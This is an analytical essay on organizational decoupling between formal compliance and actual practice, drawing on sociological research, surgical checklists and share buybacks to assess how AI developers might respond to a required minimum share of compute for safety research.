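# Organizational decoupling between formal compliance and actual practice, and what it means for required AI safety research

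## What decoupling is and what a safety research floor would require

Organizational decoupling is a lasting gap between what an organization formally adopts and what it does or achieves. It can occur in any organization that answers to outsiders. For example, a school may follow the official curriculum on paper while its teachers teach as they always have, or a hospital may have a full set of safety forms while habits in the operating theatre stay the same. Sociologists have written about such gaps since the 1970s. The idea now matters for AI policy because several groups want AI developers to spend a minimum share of their resources on safety research, and a developer could meet this requirement without changing how it builds or releases its models.

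The surgical safety checklist, a short series of checks that an operating team should go through together at set points in an operation, is a measured case of decoupling. In *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*, Brown, Bermingham and colleagues (2021) found 100% compliance in the patient notes at their own institution, but only 3.5% when observers watched operations as they took place. This was a single site, and the observed rate depends on how strictly observers score a half-done list, but similar behaviour has been reported elsewhere. For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014) interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists and learned that teams went through the list inconsistently and often recorded it as complete when it was not.

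The checklist rule and the form in the patient's notes belong to the hospital's formal structure, meaning its official offices, policies, programs and procedures as distinct from its daily work. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, the article from which most research on decoupling descends, call formal structure "a blueprint for activities". Organizations often add to the blueprint because outsiders expect it, whatever the effect on the work. This is called ceremonial adoption, and it gives them legitimacy, which is acceptance by outsiders that the organization is proper and deserves support. For example, a company needs a No Smoking sign to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces the ban. Meyer and Rowan argue more broadly that the demands of ceremony conflict with those of efficient work, so organizations keep the two apart.

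The gap can also close through recoupling, the process by which a rule that was only formal comes to govern practice. Brown and colleagues replaced the paper checklist with a reusable laminated one, ran an education campaign across the professions, coached staff and kept adjusting the procedure in response to their comments. Over five rounds of direct observation, compliance rose from 3.5% to 63%.

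A required function is integrated when it changes decisions, resources or routines in the core work, which a high compliance rate alone does not show. A surgical team could read out every item on the checklist and ignore the answers, and an observer would still record full compliance. Integration is visible when an answer changes what the team does, such as when someone gives a forgotten antibiotic or the surgeon waits while a nurse recounts the instruments.

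### Policy–practice and means–ends decoupling

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) divides decoupling into two forms. In policy–practice decoupling, an organization adopts a rule but does not carry it out, as in the hospital with perfect notes and 3.5% observed compliance. In means–ends decoupling, the organization carries out the rule, but the rule fails to achieve its purpose. The checklist would be an example if every team completed every item and patients still died or suffered complications at the same rate as before.

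There is some reason to think this happens. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, a study of a teaching hospital in Chile, reports that operative deaths and complications did not fall significantly after hospitals in Ontario introduced the checklist. Teams there may have done the checks without improving outcomes, or they may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks, in which case the checklist itself was never tested. Distinguishing these two forms of decoupling requires observing the teams at work as well as measuring outcomes.

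In some places, the checklist does seem to serve its purpose. The Chilean hospital found almost 30% lower odds of death after adopting it. In Scotland, surgical mortality fell by a relative 36.6%, according to a 2019 study of national hospital admissions that *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* summarizes. Non-surgical patients showed no such improvement over the same years. Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a wider national safety program, so the rest of the program may explain some of the decline. The same rule can probably work in one place and do little in another.

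Bromley and Powell think that means–ends decoupling has become the more common and more consequential form. Outside pressure for transparency and accountability now makes it harder for organizations to ignore their own policies, but it does not make those policies effective. They argue that when the link between an activity and its results is unclear, the effort to monitor and evaluate it makes internal structures more complex, keeps the organization perpetually reforming, and often diverts resources from its core goals. AI safety research looks like such an activity, because an auditor may be able to confirm that a team ran an experiment and still have little idea whether it made a catastrophe less likely.

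### Fraud, non-compliance and slow implementation

Fraud requires a deliberate falsehood told for gain. Some decoupling involves one, and ticking a box for a check that nobody performed at least creates a false record. But a hospital can truthfully report that it has a checklist policy, a training course and a responsible officer, and still be thoroughly decoupled. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) distinguish decoupling that managers intend from decoupling that emerges without anyone planning it. Meyer and Rowan go further in the organization's defence, writing that the confidence staff show in the official structure is "in no way fraudulent", since the same people commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes. A regulator searching for liars will therefore miss most unplanned decoupling.

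Simple non-compliance is easier to detect than decoupling. A hospital that never adopts the checklist has no policy or forms on file, and an inspector can find that out without visiting. A decoupled hospital passes the same inspection. Means–ends decoupling can occur even with perfect compliance, so penalties for breaking the rule cannot deter it.

Slow implementation is the hardest of these to tell apart from decoupling, because the two may look identical on any given day. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, treat decoupling as a process rather than a fixed state, and trace the gap to a lack of will or a lack of capacity. A hospital short of trained staff may be at 3.5% this year and on its way to 63%, while one whose surgeons regard the list as a nuisance may stay at 3.5%. Repeated measurements can distinguish the two, provided they measure the work and not the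 forms.

### What frontier AI developers do with their compute

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that build the most capable AI models. Besides people, their main input is compute, the processing capacity used to train, test and run models. It is often counted in GPU-hours (one specialized chip running for one hour). Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, describes three uses that compete for compute. Developers run finished models that answer questions, write code and do other paid work for customers. They also do capabilities research, which makes models more capable, and safety research, which makes them less likely to cause harm.

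Safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) list as central cases of capabilities work running experiments that improve algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training more capable models, and using models internally to support any of these. They also include anything else that improves capabilities, even if it improves safety too. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) concede that the boundary is too fuzzy to measure exactly, and would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than leave some capabilities research out.

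Haykel's definition in *AI Security Tax Incentives* is far broader. The proposed tax credit covers eight areas, including alignment (making AI systems act in line with human values), security against attack, data privacy, fairness and research on how people and AI systems work together. A study of how programmers get the best out of a coding assistant could plausibly qualify, though Dean and Larsen would probably call it capabilities work. A wider definition leaves more room for relabelling, which means reporting existing or unrelated work under the category that a rule rewards or requires.

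Compute is scarce because all three uses draw on the same chips. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool", and notes the company's statement that demand has historically exceeded the available capacity. An hour spent on safety research is therefore an hour that neither earns revenue nor advances the next model. Researchers cannot easily do without it, either. As Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains, progress comes from trying ideas and seeing which ones work, and people without compute cannot find out. Tadepalli uses a simple formula in which

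software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Under that formula, a group that kept all its staff but lost 90% of its compute would advance at about 35% of its former pace. The formula describes progress in AI software generally, and safety research may respond differently because some of it is theory and needs few chips. Still, the formula explains why a dispute over a safety team's standing can turn into a dispute over GPU-hours.

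Few figures have been published on the present split. Anthropic has begun to release some in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimates that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute in the week of July 13–20, 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). This estimate covers only one company and one week. Dean and Larsen's illustrative breakdown assigns 64% of all compute to capabilities research and 4% to research with minimal effects on capabilities, which is where safety research would fall. The rest serves customers, screens for misuse or stands idle. In this breakdown, research with minimal effects on capabilities takes just under 6% of research compute, close to Anthropic's estimate.

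### What a floor would count

A safety research floor is a rule that requires AI developers to devote at least a set share of compute, staff or budget to safety research. The share means little unless the rule also defines the total it is taken from. In Dean and Larsen's example, a floor of 25% of all compute would require a sixfold increase over the present 4%, while a floor of 25% of research compute would come to 17% of all compute.

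Compute has attracted the most detailed proposals. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, suggests a minimum of around 25%. One attraction of compute is that its use can be checked. Anthropic, quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026), calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. But the verifiable part is mainly how many chips ran and for how long. Deciding whether a given job was safety research still takes judgment, and Gan observes that legitimate safety research can also advance capabilities. Any floor would also need records to check. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much compute goes to AI research, safety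 research and customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. This scheme, too, is still only a proposal.

Money is the more traditional measure. Gan cites a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Haykel's tax credit is voluntary, so it isn't a floor, but like a floor it would require someone to decide which spending qualifies. A floor might also borrow the credit's rule that a developer could claim it only if its qualifying spending exceeded the previous year's. Auditors are familiar with budgets, but a dollar figure doesn't show what the money bought, and a developer that rents out its own chips or charges itself for them has some freedom in setting the price.

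A staff floor would count safety researchers or their hours. It is the easiest version to understand and perhaps the easiest to meet without doing more safety research, because a company can quickly change job titles. Even if the titles were accurate, a company could meet the floor with a large safety team that struggles to get compute.

No safety research floor appears to be in force anywhere as of early December 2026. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* points out that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks, let alone sets a share of resources for safety research. A US federal bill would add transparency duties, incident reporting and independent audits, but LawAI's analysis of it lists no minimum research share. OpenAI's 2023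 pledge of 20% of the compute it had then secured was voluntary. On November 19, 2026, ptd (2026), *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a post on the forum LessWrong, still argued for a first commitment of this kind. ECI is an index of model ability.

Nobody can yet observe how AI developers behave under a safety research floor, but we can observe how other organizations have responded to comparable obligations. Some companies had to adopt policies, some firms' tax treatment depended on their research share, and some plants and agencies had to maintain a safety function, meaning a team, officer or program assigned to reduce harm from the organization's work. The question is when a required function changes an organization's core work. For an AI developer, that work is deciding what to train, how to train it and when to release it. A safety team changes that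 work if its findings delay a release, but not if it uses its full quarter of the compute and publishes good papers that the people who decide on releases never read.

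## Why theory expects organizations to comply in form only

Meyer and Rowan wanted to explain why organizations have formal structure even when it does not govern the work. They set out to replace theories, going back to the sociologist Max Weber, which held that formal structure spread because it was the most effective way to coordinate complicated work. If organizations kept departments and procedures only because they helped with the work, a safety team whose papers nobody read would soon lose its funding. But researchers who looked inside organizations kept finding that staff broke the rules, decisions were not carried out, and evaluation was too vague to coordinate anything.

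### From rules to legitimacy to decoupling

According to Meyer and Rowan, people in modern societies have firm ideas about what a proper organization contains, such as a personnel department, an accounting system or a safety program. Laws, courts, professional schools and public opinion reinforce these ideas. Meyer and Rowan call them myths, meaning rules that present a structure as the rational means to a social purpose and that people take for granted without checking whether it works. A myth in this sense need not be false, since a safety department may well prevent accidents, but a large company would need one even if it did not.

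Proposition 3 in the article is that organizations that build socially approved elements into their formal structure gain legitimacy, and with it resources and better odds of survival. In one of the article's examples, economic forecasting, a company's economists can reassure investors even if no one reads or believes their analyses, and when a plan fails, managers can point to the analyses to show that they acted prudently. At the extreme, a defence contractor may collect its payment for following the agreed procedures even though the product does not work. Meyer and Rowan also remark that the right label can turn an activity into a valuable service, which is the basic incentive for relabelling.

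An organization can therefore survive through efficiency or through conformity, and most need some of both, but the two often conflict. A university that hires a Nobel laureate may gain grants, better students and reputation, but it gets less teaching for its money. Rules are also general, so a curriculum written for every school may not suit the pupils in one classroom. And rules from different sources contradict each other. For example, officials at several levels of government and individual teachers may all say that they decide what a school teaches. An organization that tried to follow every rule closely would keep running into these contradictions, and inspections would document them.

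Meyer and Rowan consider four ways an organization could resolve the conflict between ceremonial rules and efficiency, and they find a problem with each. The organization could refuse the ceremony, but it would lose a source of support and might still be unable to prove that it was efficient. It could follow the rules rigidly and cut itself off from outsiders, but people would notice that it could no longer manage its dealings with them. It could admit that its structure does not fit its work, but that would destroy the legitimacy the structure was meant to provide. Or it could promise reform, but promising the right structure later would discredit the current one.

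What remains is to leave the structure standing and keep it from interfering with the work. Proposition 4 says that because attempts at control and coordination lead to conflict and lost legitimacy, such organizations decouple the elements of their structure from daily activity and from each other. Managers have several devices for this:

- They delegate the work to professionals and leave them to it.
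- They state goals vaguely, or put a category in the place of a result. Hospitals undertake to treat patients, which is easier to guarantee than curing them.
- They drop data on results or keep it out of sight.
- They neglect to implement programs, and they turn inspection and evaluation into ceremony.
- They let staff coordinate informally, since the official rules would produce contradictions if anyone applied them, and they prize people who get along with others.

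A company with a required safety team could easily use these devices. Managers would hire respected researchers and let them set their own agenda, which the researchers would probably welcome. The team's mission would be to advance safety in general. Annual reports would count papers, staff and GPU-hours, but nobody would record how many findings had changed a training run. This could happen without anyone being hostile to safety research, since good research managers often let their staff set their own agenda on purpose.

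An organization that avoids inspection needs something else to keep people believing in its structure. Meyer and Rowan call this substitute a logic of confidence and good faith, in which everyone acts as if everyone else were doing their assigned job. People avoid looking too closely, are discreet about what they do see, and overlook anomalies. According to Proposition 5, the more an organization's structure derives from myths, the more elaborate its displays of confidence, satisfaction and good faith. Under Proposition 6, these organizations also try to minimize inspection and evaluation by both their own managers and outsiders. An evaluation implies that the good faith may be misplaced, and it lowers morale even when it finds no problems.

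Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government agencies tend to accept credentials and vague goals at face value, because relying on an organization's formal category makes for a more stable relationship than trying to control it. Meyer and Rowan observed that US federal authorities usually evaluated social programs they did not fully control, but not those they did. The choice of which programs to evaluate may therefore depend as much on who wants control as on which programs most need checking. If so, officials who had campaigned for a safety research floor and now had to defend it might be lenient in judging whether it worked.

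### Why research and safety are likely candidates

Decoupling should be more common in some organizations than in others. Meyer and Rowan place organizations on a continuum according to how well people understand what produces the results and how clear the standards are for judging them. Carmakers are near one end. Customers and governments can inspect every car, and a defective one can lead to legal action against its maker. Carmakers' survival depends heavily on efficiency, so managers have reason to keep structure and work aligned. Schools are near the other end because it is much harder to show that a graduate is defective, and because schools depend more on people's confidence in them.

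Meyer and Rowan group research and development units with schools and government bureaucracies. They also mention safety departments as units whose contribution to the product nobody can measure. Accountants assume that such a unit is necessary and value it at the going price outside the organization. A required safety research team fits both descriptions. The theory predicts that companies would set one up quickly and visibly, judge it by its cost and by its standing among outsiders, and resist attempts to find out what it changed.

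Much capabilities research is easier to judge than most safety research, because customers use the resulting model and either pay for it or leave. Suppose a manager has to cut 1,000 GPU-hours from one of the two. The effect of cutting capabilities research may show in the next product, while the effect of cutting safety research may show only after an accident, or never. Managers could therefore shift compute away from safety even if they value both equally.

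An activity can move along the continuum. Meyer and Rowan describe how American schools once gave specific training that outsiders judged by strict standards of efficiency, and later offered a vaguer service judged by certification. Movement in the other direction should also be possible. If developers and regulators agreed on a test that a safety technique had to pass before a model's release, part of safety research would move towards the carmakers' end. It is unclear how large that part could be, because nobody has observed the worst accidents the research is meant to prevent.

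Meyer and Rowan suggest that relying on good faith may be the most reasonable way to get people's best efforts when official rules fit the work badly. They leave open whether decoupling harms society. It can shelter ineffective work, but it can also commit people to larger purposes and so serve those purposes better in the long run. Their article is theoretical, uses illustrations rather than systematic data, and ends with hypotheses for others to test. One is that banks lend more to firms that attach econometric projections to their plans.

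The reliance on appearances is perhaps the weakest point. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, recall that the sociologists Tolbert and Zucker asked in 1996 whether a structure can keep its symbolic power once it is widely known to have almost no effect on behaviour. A possible answer comes from the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who argues that courts come to accept the structures themselves as evidence of compliance. Organizations would then have a reason to keep the structures even if people no longer believed in them.

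### Responses other than decoupling

In Meyer and Rowan's account, organizations mostly adapt to rules that others have made, although powerful ones also shape the rules, as when carmakers try to influence the legal standards for cars. Oliver (1991), in *Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes*, gives organizations' choices a much larger role and sets out five responses in order of increasing resistance. An organization can acquiesce, or compromise by bargaining and meeting part of the demand. It can avoid the demand by concealing non-compliance, shielding its work from inspection or leaving the field. Decoupling is mainly a form of avoidance. An organization can also defy the demand openly, or manipulate by trying to co-opt, influence or control the people who make it.

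Oliver also predicts that organizations will resist more when outsiders make conflicting demands, when a demand clashes with the organization's goals, and when it takes away discretion over important decisions. They should resist less when they expect complying to bring legitimacy or efficiency, when they depend heavily on those who make the demand, and when the law backs the demand with real sanctions.

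A safety research floor would give developers reasons both to comply and to resist. It would have the force of law, but it would also reduce developers' discretion over their scarcest input while investors and customers kept asking for more capable models. Oliver's account suggests that developers might first lobby over what counts as safety research, then turn to avoidance if they lost. A company that wins a loose definition has little need to decouple policy from practice, because it can meet the letter of the rule with work it was already doing, which someone checking only for violations would miss.

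Almost any behaviour fits one of the five responses, so the list is hard to disprove. The scheme's predictions about conditions are easier to test. Crilly and colleagues studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with insiders and outsiders. They found that firms facing identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons, which a theory based only on outside pressure cannot explain.

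### Whether monitoring closes the gap or moves it

Proposition 6 applies best when outsiders prefer not to inspect. If auditors, journalists and campaigners do check whether an organization follows its own policies, the safest course may be to follow them whether or not they work. This explains the shift towards means–ends decoupling that Bromley and Powell describe. The shift departs from the older theory less than it seems to, because a hospital that faithfully treats patients without curing them is already following a rule without achieving the rule's purpose.

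The side effects that Bromley and Powell expect from monitoring could occur under a floor. A developer might hire staff to classify every compute job, rewrite the categories each year after auditors complain, and take up more and more of its safety researchers' time with paperwork, even if the share it reports is always accurate.

Wijen (2014), in *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, argues that closing the first gap can widen the second in opaque fields, where observers have trouble seeing what organizations do, tracing effects to causes and measuring results. His main example is voluntary sustainability standards, such as the Fairtrade label on coffee and cocoa or the Marine Stewardship Council's label on fish.

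Three things make such a field opaque. Cause and effect are hard to trace, so a well-meaning company may not know what would help. Practices vary so much that a company looking for an example may copy the wrong one. And outsiders cannot easily see what happens on remote farms and in distant factories, so a company that wants to cheat often can. The people who write the standards respond with concrete, uniform rules, rewards backed by enforcement, and training in "best practices". Wijen's first proposition is that the more opaque the field, the less likely companies are to comply in substance without these measures.

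But the same measures can hinder the goal. A flat ban on child labour is easy to check, but small farmers told critics of Fairtrade that enforcing it could reduce families' income, and with it their children's chances of going to school. The same critics reported that a rule requiring farmers to join cooperatives, which should have strengthened their position, worsened existing exploitation by local cocoa bosses. Uniform rules also become less suitable as conditions change. Fixed fishing quotas, for example, may backfire because fish populations migrate. Rigid rules also exclude solutions that the rule-makers didn't foresee, even ones that would serve the goal better. Wijen's second proposition is that in more opaque fields, institutions with a strong focus on compliance are less likely to reach their goals.

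These examples show that strict rules can do harm, but not that stricter standards do worse on average. The Fairtrade cases also come from a single critical report. Wijen describes the wider research on sustainability standards as inconclusive, since some studies find a positive impact, some a modest one, and others no correlation with results or a negative one. A trade-off between compliance and achievement would help explain these mixed findings, but so would weak enforcement or a tendency for poor performers to join voluntary schemes for the label.

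Wijen thinks rule-makers can soften the trade-off in three ways. They can trace side effects before settling on a rule. In a very poor region, for instance, limiting children's working hours and requiring employers to provide schooling might do more good than banning child labor. They can also choose members who share the goal and keep training them to pursue it, which allows for fewer and simpler rules. And they can apply a few core principles to everyone while tailoring the rest to groups in similar circumstances. The second remedy would be hard to carry over into law, since a legislature cannot exempt companies from regulation just because they don't share its aims.

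For a safety research floor, the trade-off would depend mainly on how safety research is defined. A loose definition would make it easy to relabel other work as safety research. A closed list of approved topics would prevent much of this, but it would also steer researchers towards the topics legislators knew about when they wrote it, in a field where nobody knows which approaches will work. Reserving a quarter of compute for safety research is far less rigid than a Fairtrade rulebook, because it does not specify how to do the research. Wijen's worry applies more to the detailed rules an auditor would need to decide which jobs count towards the quarter.

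### The dispute over means and ends

Haack and Schoeneborn object to Wijen's argument on two grounds. First, they argue that the two gaps should not share a name. A company that adopts a policy and ignores it has a legitimacy problem once people start checking, and they can respond with sanctions, whereas a company that works hard at a policy and still fails has a technical problem and needs better methods or a better design. Second, they trace Meyer and Rowan's theory to a tradition that studies how people build a shared social reality. That tradition does not treat ends as fixed and separable from means, since people often discover their goals only when they see what means they have.

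Their second objection is that Wijen treats decoupling as static. Companies and their critics work out goals and methods as they go along, and a company that talks about its ideals before living up to them may become "morally entrapped", because others can now criticize it for falling short. On this view, a period of decoupling can eventually lead companies to follow a standard in practice.

Wijen (2015), in *Coupling, Not Decoupling, Should Be Institutional Theory's Mantra*, replies that the two critics do not contest the core of the argument, and that theorists ought to help people who design rules for real problems. Wijen adds that Meyer and Rowan themselves describe formal structures as supposed means to desirable ends. Wijen concedes that symbolic adoption may become substantive over time, but doubts that the gap will ever close completely in an opaque field, because people will still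 interpret the same rule differently and have different interests. For example, a company that joined a standard for market access will still care about the cost of pollution controls, even after discussing them at length with campaigners.

Haack and Schoeneborn are right that the remedies differ, even if the choice of name matters little outside the discipline. This difference makes Wijen's warning more useful. If an inspectorate treats every disappointing result as non-compliance, it will respond to a technical failure with more scrutiny, which may do nothing to fix it.

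### Whether ceremony grows into practice

The idea that decoupling can be a passing phase has since become a formal model. Research on corporate responsibility (companies' social and environmental commitments) was divided over transparency. Some researchers held that outside scrutiny forces companies to do what they say, while others held that companies need some freedom from scrutiny to experiment with unfamiliar practices and learn how to use them. Haack and Schoeneborn (2015), in *Exploring the Institutionalization of Corporate Responsibility*, argue that each view can be right at a different stage.

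Haack and Schoeneborn model adoption as a Markov chain, in which a company's chance of moving to a new state depends only on its present state. Each company is in one of three states: it has not adopted the practice, has adopted it ceremonially, or has adopted it substantively, meaning it carries the practice out. The chances of moving between these states depend on whether outsiders can see what companies do. Haack and Schoeneborn compare four cases: lasting transparency, lasting opacity, opacity followed by transparency, and transparency followed by opacity.

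Substantive adoption is highest when opacity is followed by transparency, provided that companies rarely go straight from no adoption to substantive adoption and that substantive adopters rarely fall back while outsiders are watching. This holds even if few ceremonial adopters convert once transparency arrives.

Some invented numbers can show why. Take 100 companies, none of which has adopted the practice. Under transparency, suppose that 2% of the non-adopters adopt it substantively each year, that nobody adopts it ceremonially for fear of exposure, and that nobody who has adopted it gives it up. After ten years of this, the number of substantive adopters is

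100 × (1 − 0.98^10) ≈ 18.

Now suppose instead that the first three years are opaque, and that in each of them half of the remaining non-adopters adopt the practice ceremonially. On average, 87.5 companies will then have it on paper and none will carry it out. Transparency follows for seven years, during which 10% of the ceremonial adopters convert each year and the rest stay as they are, while non-adopters again convert at 2%. The total after ten years is

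87.5 × (1 − 0.9^7) + 12.5 × (1 − 0.98^7) ≈ 47.

With these numbers, three years of ceremonial adoption more than doubles the final count. The advantage disappears if fewer than about 3% of the ceremonial adopters convert each year, which is a low rate.

Haack, Martignoni and Schoeneborn (2021), in *A bait-and-switch model of corporate social responsibility*, call the opaque period the bait and the move to transparency the switch. They add the conditions that abandoning the practice is difficult and that companies' motives for ceremonial adoption are hypocritical rather than opportunistic. Opacity helps if it draws in companies that would otherwise have done nothing, but it does damage if it lets companies that would have carried out the practice do less.

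Someone also has to make the switch, and the University of Lausanne (2016), in a summary of the research for general readers, suggests that the compliant companies will. As ceremonial adopters become more common, outsiders can no longer tell which companies do the work, so those that do it press for transparency across the industry to set themselves apart. This is plausible where customers or investors reward the difference, but elsewhere compliant companies have less to gain from fighting the rest of their industry.

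These results come from simulated companies, as *Why Transparency May Not Be Best in Facilitating Corporate responsibility* (Schoeneborn and Haack, 2017) makes clear. In the 2015 paper, they had already acknowledged that the assumed probabilities needed firmer empirical support. The more general idea that gaps between policy and practice can close with time does not depend on the simulation. Researchers who spent long periods inside schools and laboratories have watched rules that had existed only on paper take hold in practice, and *Timely hypocrisy?* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen) criticizes most research on corporate hypocrisy for comparing talk and action only in the present.

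Meyer and Rowan already give a reason to expect entrenchment, since they regard a loosely coupled organization as a stable solution. Displays of confidence discourage the questions that would expose the gap, and managers who have avoided evaluation have good reason to keep avoiding it. The companies that accepted a requirement they could meet in form would also have the most to lose from a switch to requiring actual practice, and they could lobby against it. Wijen's point about lasting differences of interest supports the same conclusion. I expect formal compliance to grow into actual practice mainly where someone outside these companies can impose transparency, and the gap to become entrenched where the companies can postpone it.

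The bait-and-switch model suits voluntary pledges better than a legal minimum. Its benefit comes from companies that would otherwise not adopt the practice at all, and a law already denies them that option. The model might still support a grace period in which developers could build up their records and methods without penalty. Legislators could write the end of that period into the law, so that the switch would not depend on lobbying by compliant companies. But a grace period would delay real compliance. In the invented example, the industry complies in form only for three years, and AI developers could release several generations of models in that time.

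### Whether more rules can mean less control

Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, proposes that growing regulation may leave an organization with less control over its AI systems than it had before. This is more pessimistic than ordinary decoupling, in which the formal structure merely fails to affect the work. In this account, authority scatters across compliance, legal, ethics and security departments, and committees multiply without gaining any power to stop a deployment. Technical control passes to outside vendors, and layers of review slow urgent action.

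Frimpong offers this as a hypothesis for others to test and presents no data. He writes mainly about banks, hospitals, insurers and public agencies that rely on other companies' AI, so his point about vendors matters little for a developer that trains its own models. Scattered authority could still be a problem for such a developer. If a floor led it to set up a second safety team, each team might assume that the other would object to a dangerous release, and neither team might have the authority to block it.

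### What would count against each account

The accounts make different predictions about what happens after outsiders impose a requirement, and each could turn out to be wrong.

| Account | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Meyer and Rowan | Organizations adopt the structure readily but change their work little, especially where output is hard to judge, and they avoid evaluation. | Core decisions change even where output is hard to judge, and organizations invite outsiders to evaluate the results. |
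| Oliver | Resistance rises with conflicting demands and lost discretion, and falls with dependence and legal coercion. | Organizations respond in much the same way whatever the sanctions and conflicts. |
| Bromley and Powell | Monitoring brings practice into line with policy, while results lag and administration grows. | Closely monitored organizations still ignore their policies, or results improve along with compliance. |
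| Wijen | In opaque fields, stricter uniform rules raise compliance at the expense of the goal. | Stricter rules in such fields improve both compliance and results. |
| Haack, Martignoni and Schoeneborn | Under their conditions, early opacity followed by transparency yields more substantive adoption than transparency from the start. | Ceremonial adopters stay ceremonial or withdraw after the switch, and industries with early scrutiny do better. |
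| Frimpong | Added layers of oversight weaken and delay intervention. | Organizations with more oversight intervene at least as quickly and effectively as before. |

An audited report that 25% of a developer's compute goes to safety research would fit most of these accounts. Choosing between them would require knowing what the researchers did before and after the rule, and whether anyone else in the company acted on their work.

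A wide gap in the first year fits both the bait-and-switch model and Meyer and Rowan's stable decoupling. The best way to distinguish them would be to follow the same organizations before and after outside scrutiny changes. The policy–practice gap is the easiest part to test, because public records can show both that a company announced a policy and whether it carried the policy out.

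## Company records of policies adopted and policies carried out

Most early evidence on decoupling came from case studies of single organizations. At one small liberal arts college, for example, an affirmative action officer issued the policy statements the law required, while decisions about hiring and promotion stayed as discretionary as before. A case study can show that a gap exists and how people maintain it, but not which kinds of organization have larger gaps. To learn that, researchers need to know whether each of several hundred organizations adopted a policy and how far it carried the policy out. Adoption is usually easy to establish, since companies announce policies that they want outsiders to notice. Data on implementation exist mainly where carrying out a policy produces something countable, such as shares bought or stock granted.

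With both figures, the gap is simple arithmetic:

decoupling = 1 − (amount carried out ÷ amount authorized).

A company that authorizes the purchase of 10 million shares and buys 4 million scores 0.6, the fraction it did not buy. A developer that reserved 10 million GPU-hours for safety research and used 4 million would get the same score.

### Share buybacks that companies announced and did not make

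In a share buyback, a company buys its own stock, giving cash to its shareholders. During the 1980s, pension funds and other large investors worried that managers were spending spare cash on empire-building and perks, and buyback plans became a popular way to reassure them. The board of directors approves the plan as a written policy, which states the number of shares and how the company will pay for them. It sets no date, so a company can announce a plan and buy nothing.

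This made buybacks a good test of which companies decouple, according to Westphal and Zajac's *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001). They studied 412 large and medium-sized US companies from 1985 to 1991. Between September 1986 and December 1990, these companies adopted 544 buyback plans, compared with 148 in the previous five years. Westphal and Zajac measured implementation in each of the five years after adoption by dividing the number of shares a company bought that year by the number available under its plan. The average was 9% a year. The companies look better over a longer period, because on average they had bought about 43% of the shares authorized under their earlier plans.

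Cash that goes to shareholders is cash that the chief executive can no longer spend on acquisitions or expansion. Westphal and Zajac therefore expected chief executives who dominated their boards to announce plans and leave them unfilled. Their index of the chief executive's power over the board combines four facts:

- how long the chief executive has served, compared with the average director;
- what share of the directors joined the board after the chief executive took office;
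- whether the chief executive also chairs the board;
- how much stock the directors own, which counts against the chief executive's power.

Only companies that adopt a plan can fail to carry it out, and adopters may differ from other companies. If companies with powerful chief executives were especially quick to announce plans, a comparison among adopters could give the wrong answer for large companies in general. To address this, Westphal and Zajac used a two-stage method called a Heckman selection model. The first stage uses 2,652 company-years, including those without a plan, to estimate how likely each company was to adopt one at a given time. The second stage models how much the adopters bought, with the first-stage estimate as one of the explanatory variables. The method cannot adjust for reasons to adopt that the first-stage variables don't capture.

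Purchases were less common under powerful chief executives, but the effect is small. When the index rises by one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average), yearly purchases fall by about 0.4 percentage points, or a twentieth of the 9% average. This estimate is only twice its standard error, and Westphal and Zajac used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for a result to count as significant. The raw correlation between power and purchases is −0.22, which would imply a fall of about 3 percentage points. Most of that association disappears in the full model, which also accounts for the companies' finances, industries and board ties.

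Board ties had larger effects. Many directors sit on several boards, so they see how other companies treat their own plans. The model predicts that a company sharing directors with companies that bought none of the shares they had authorized will buy 2 percentage points less a year than an otherwise identical company sharing directors with companies that bought all of them. For a more distant tie, through the board of the same bank or other financial institution, the difference is 1.6 points.

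Westphal and Zajac interpret this as directors learning, by watching another company, that a company can ignore its plan without consequences. Whether anyone uses that knowledge depends on how powerful the chief executive is. In the version of the model that lets power and ties interact, the difference between the two companies is about 0.9 points if the chief executive's power is one standard deviation below average, and about 3.5 points if it is one standard deviation above.

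Companies that had failed to carry out one policy also tended to do less to carry out another. Those that had left an earlier executive pay plan unused bought about 1 percentage point less of their stock each year than those that had used theirs in full. Earlier unfilled buyback plans had a weaker effect, which was significant in only one of the four versions of the model. This may be because, as Westphal and Zajac suggest, some companies feared that outsiders would notice if they broke the same promise twice.

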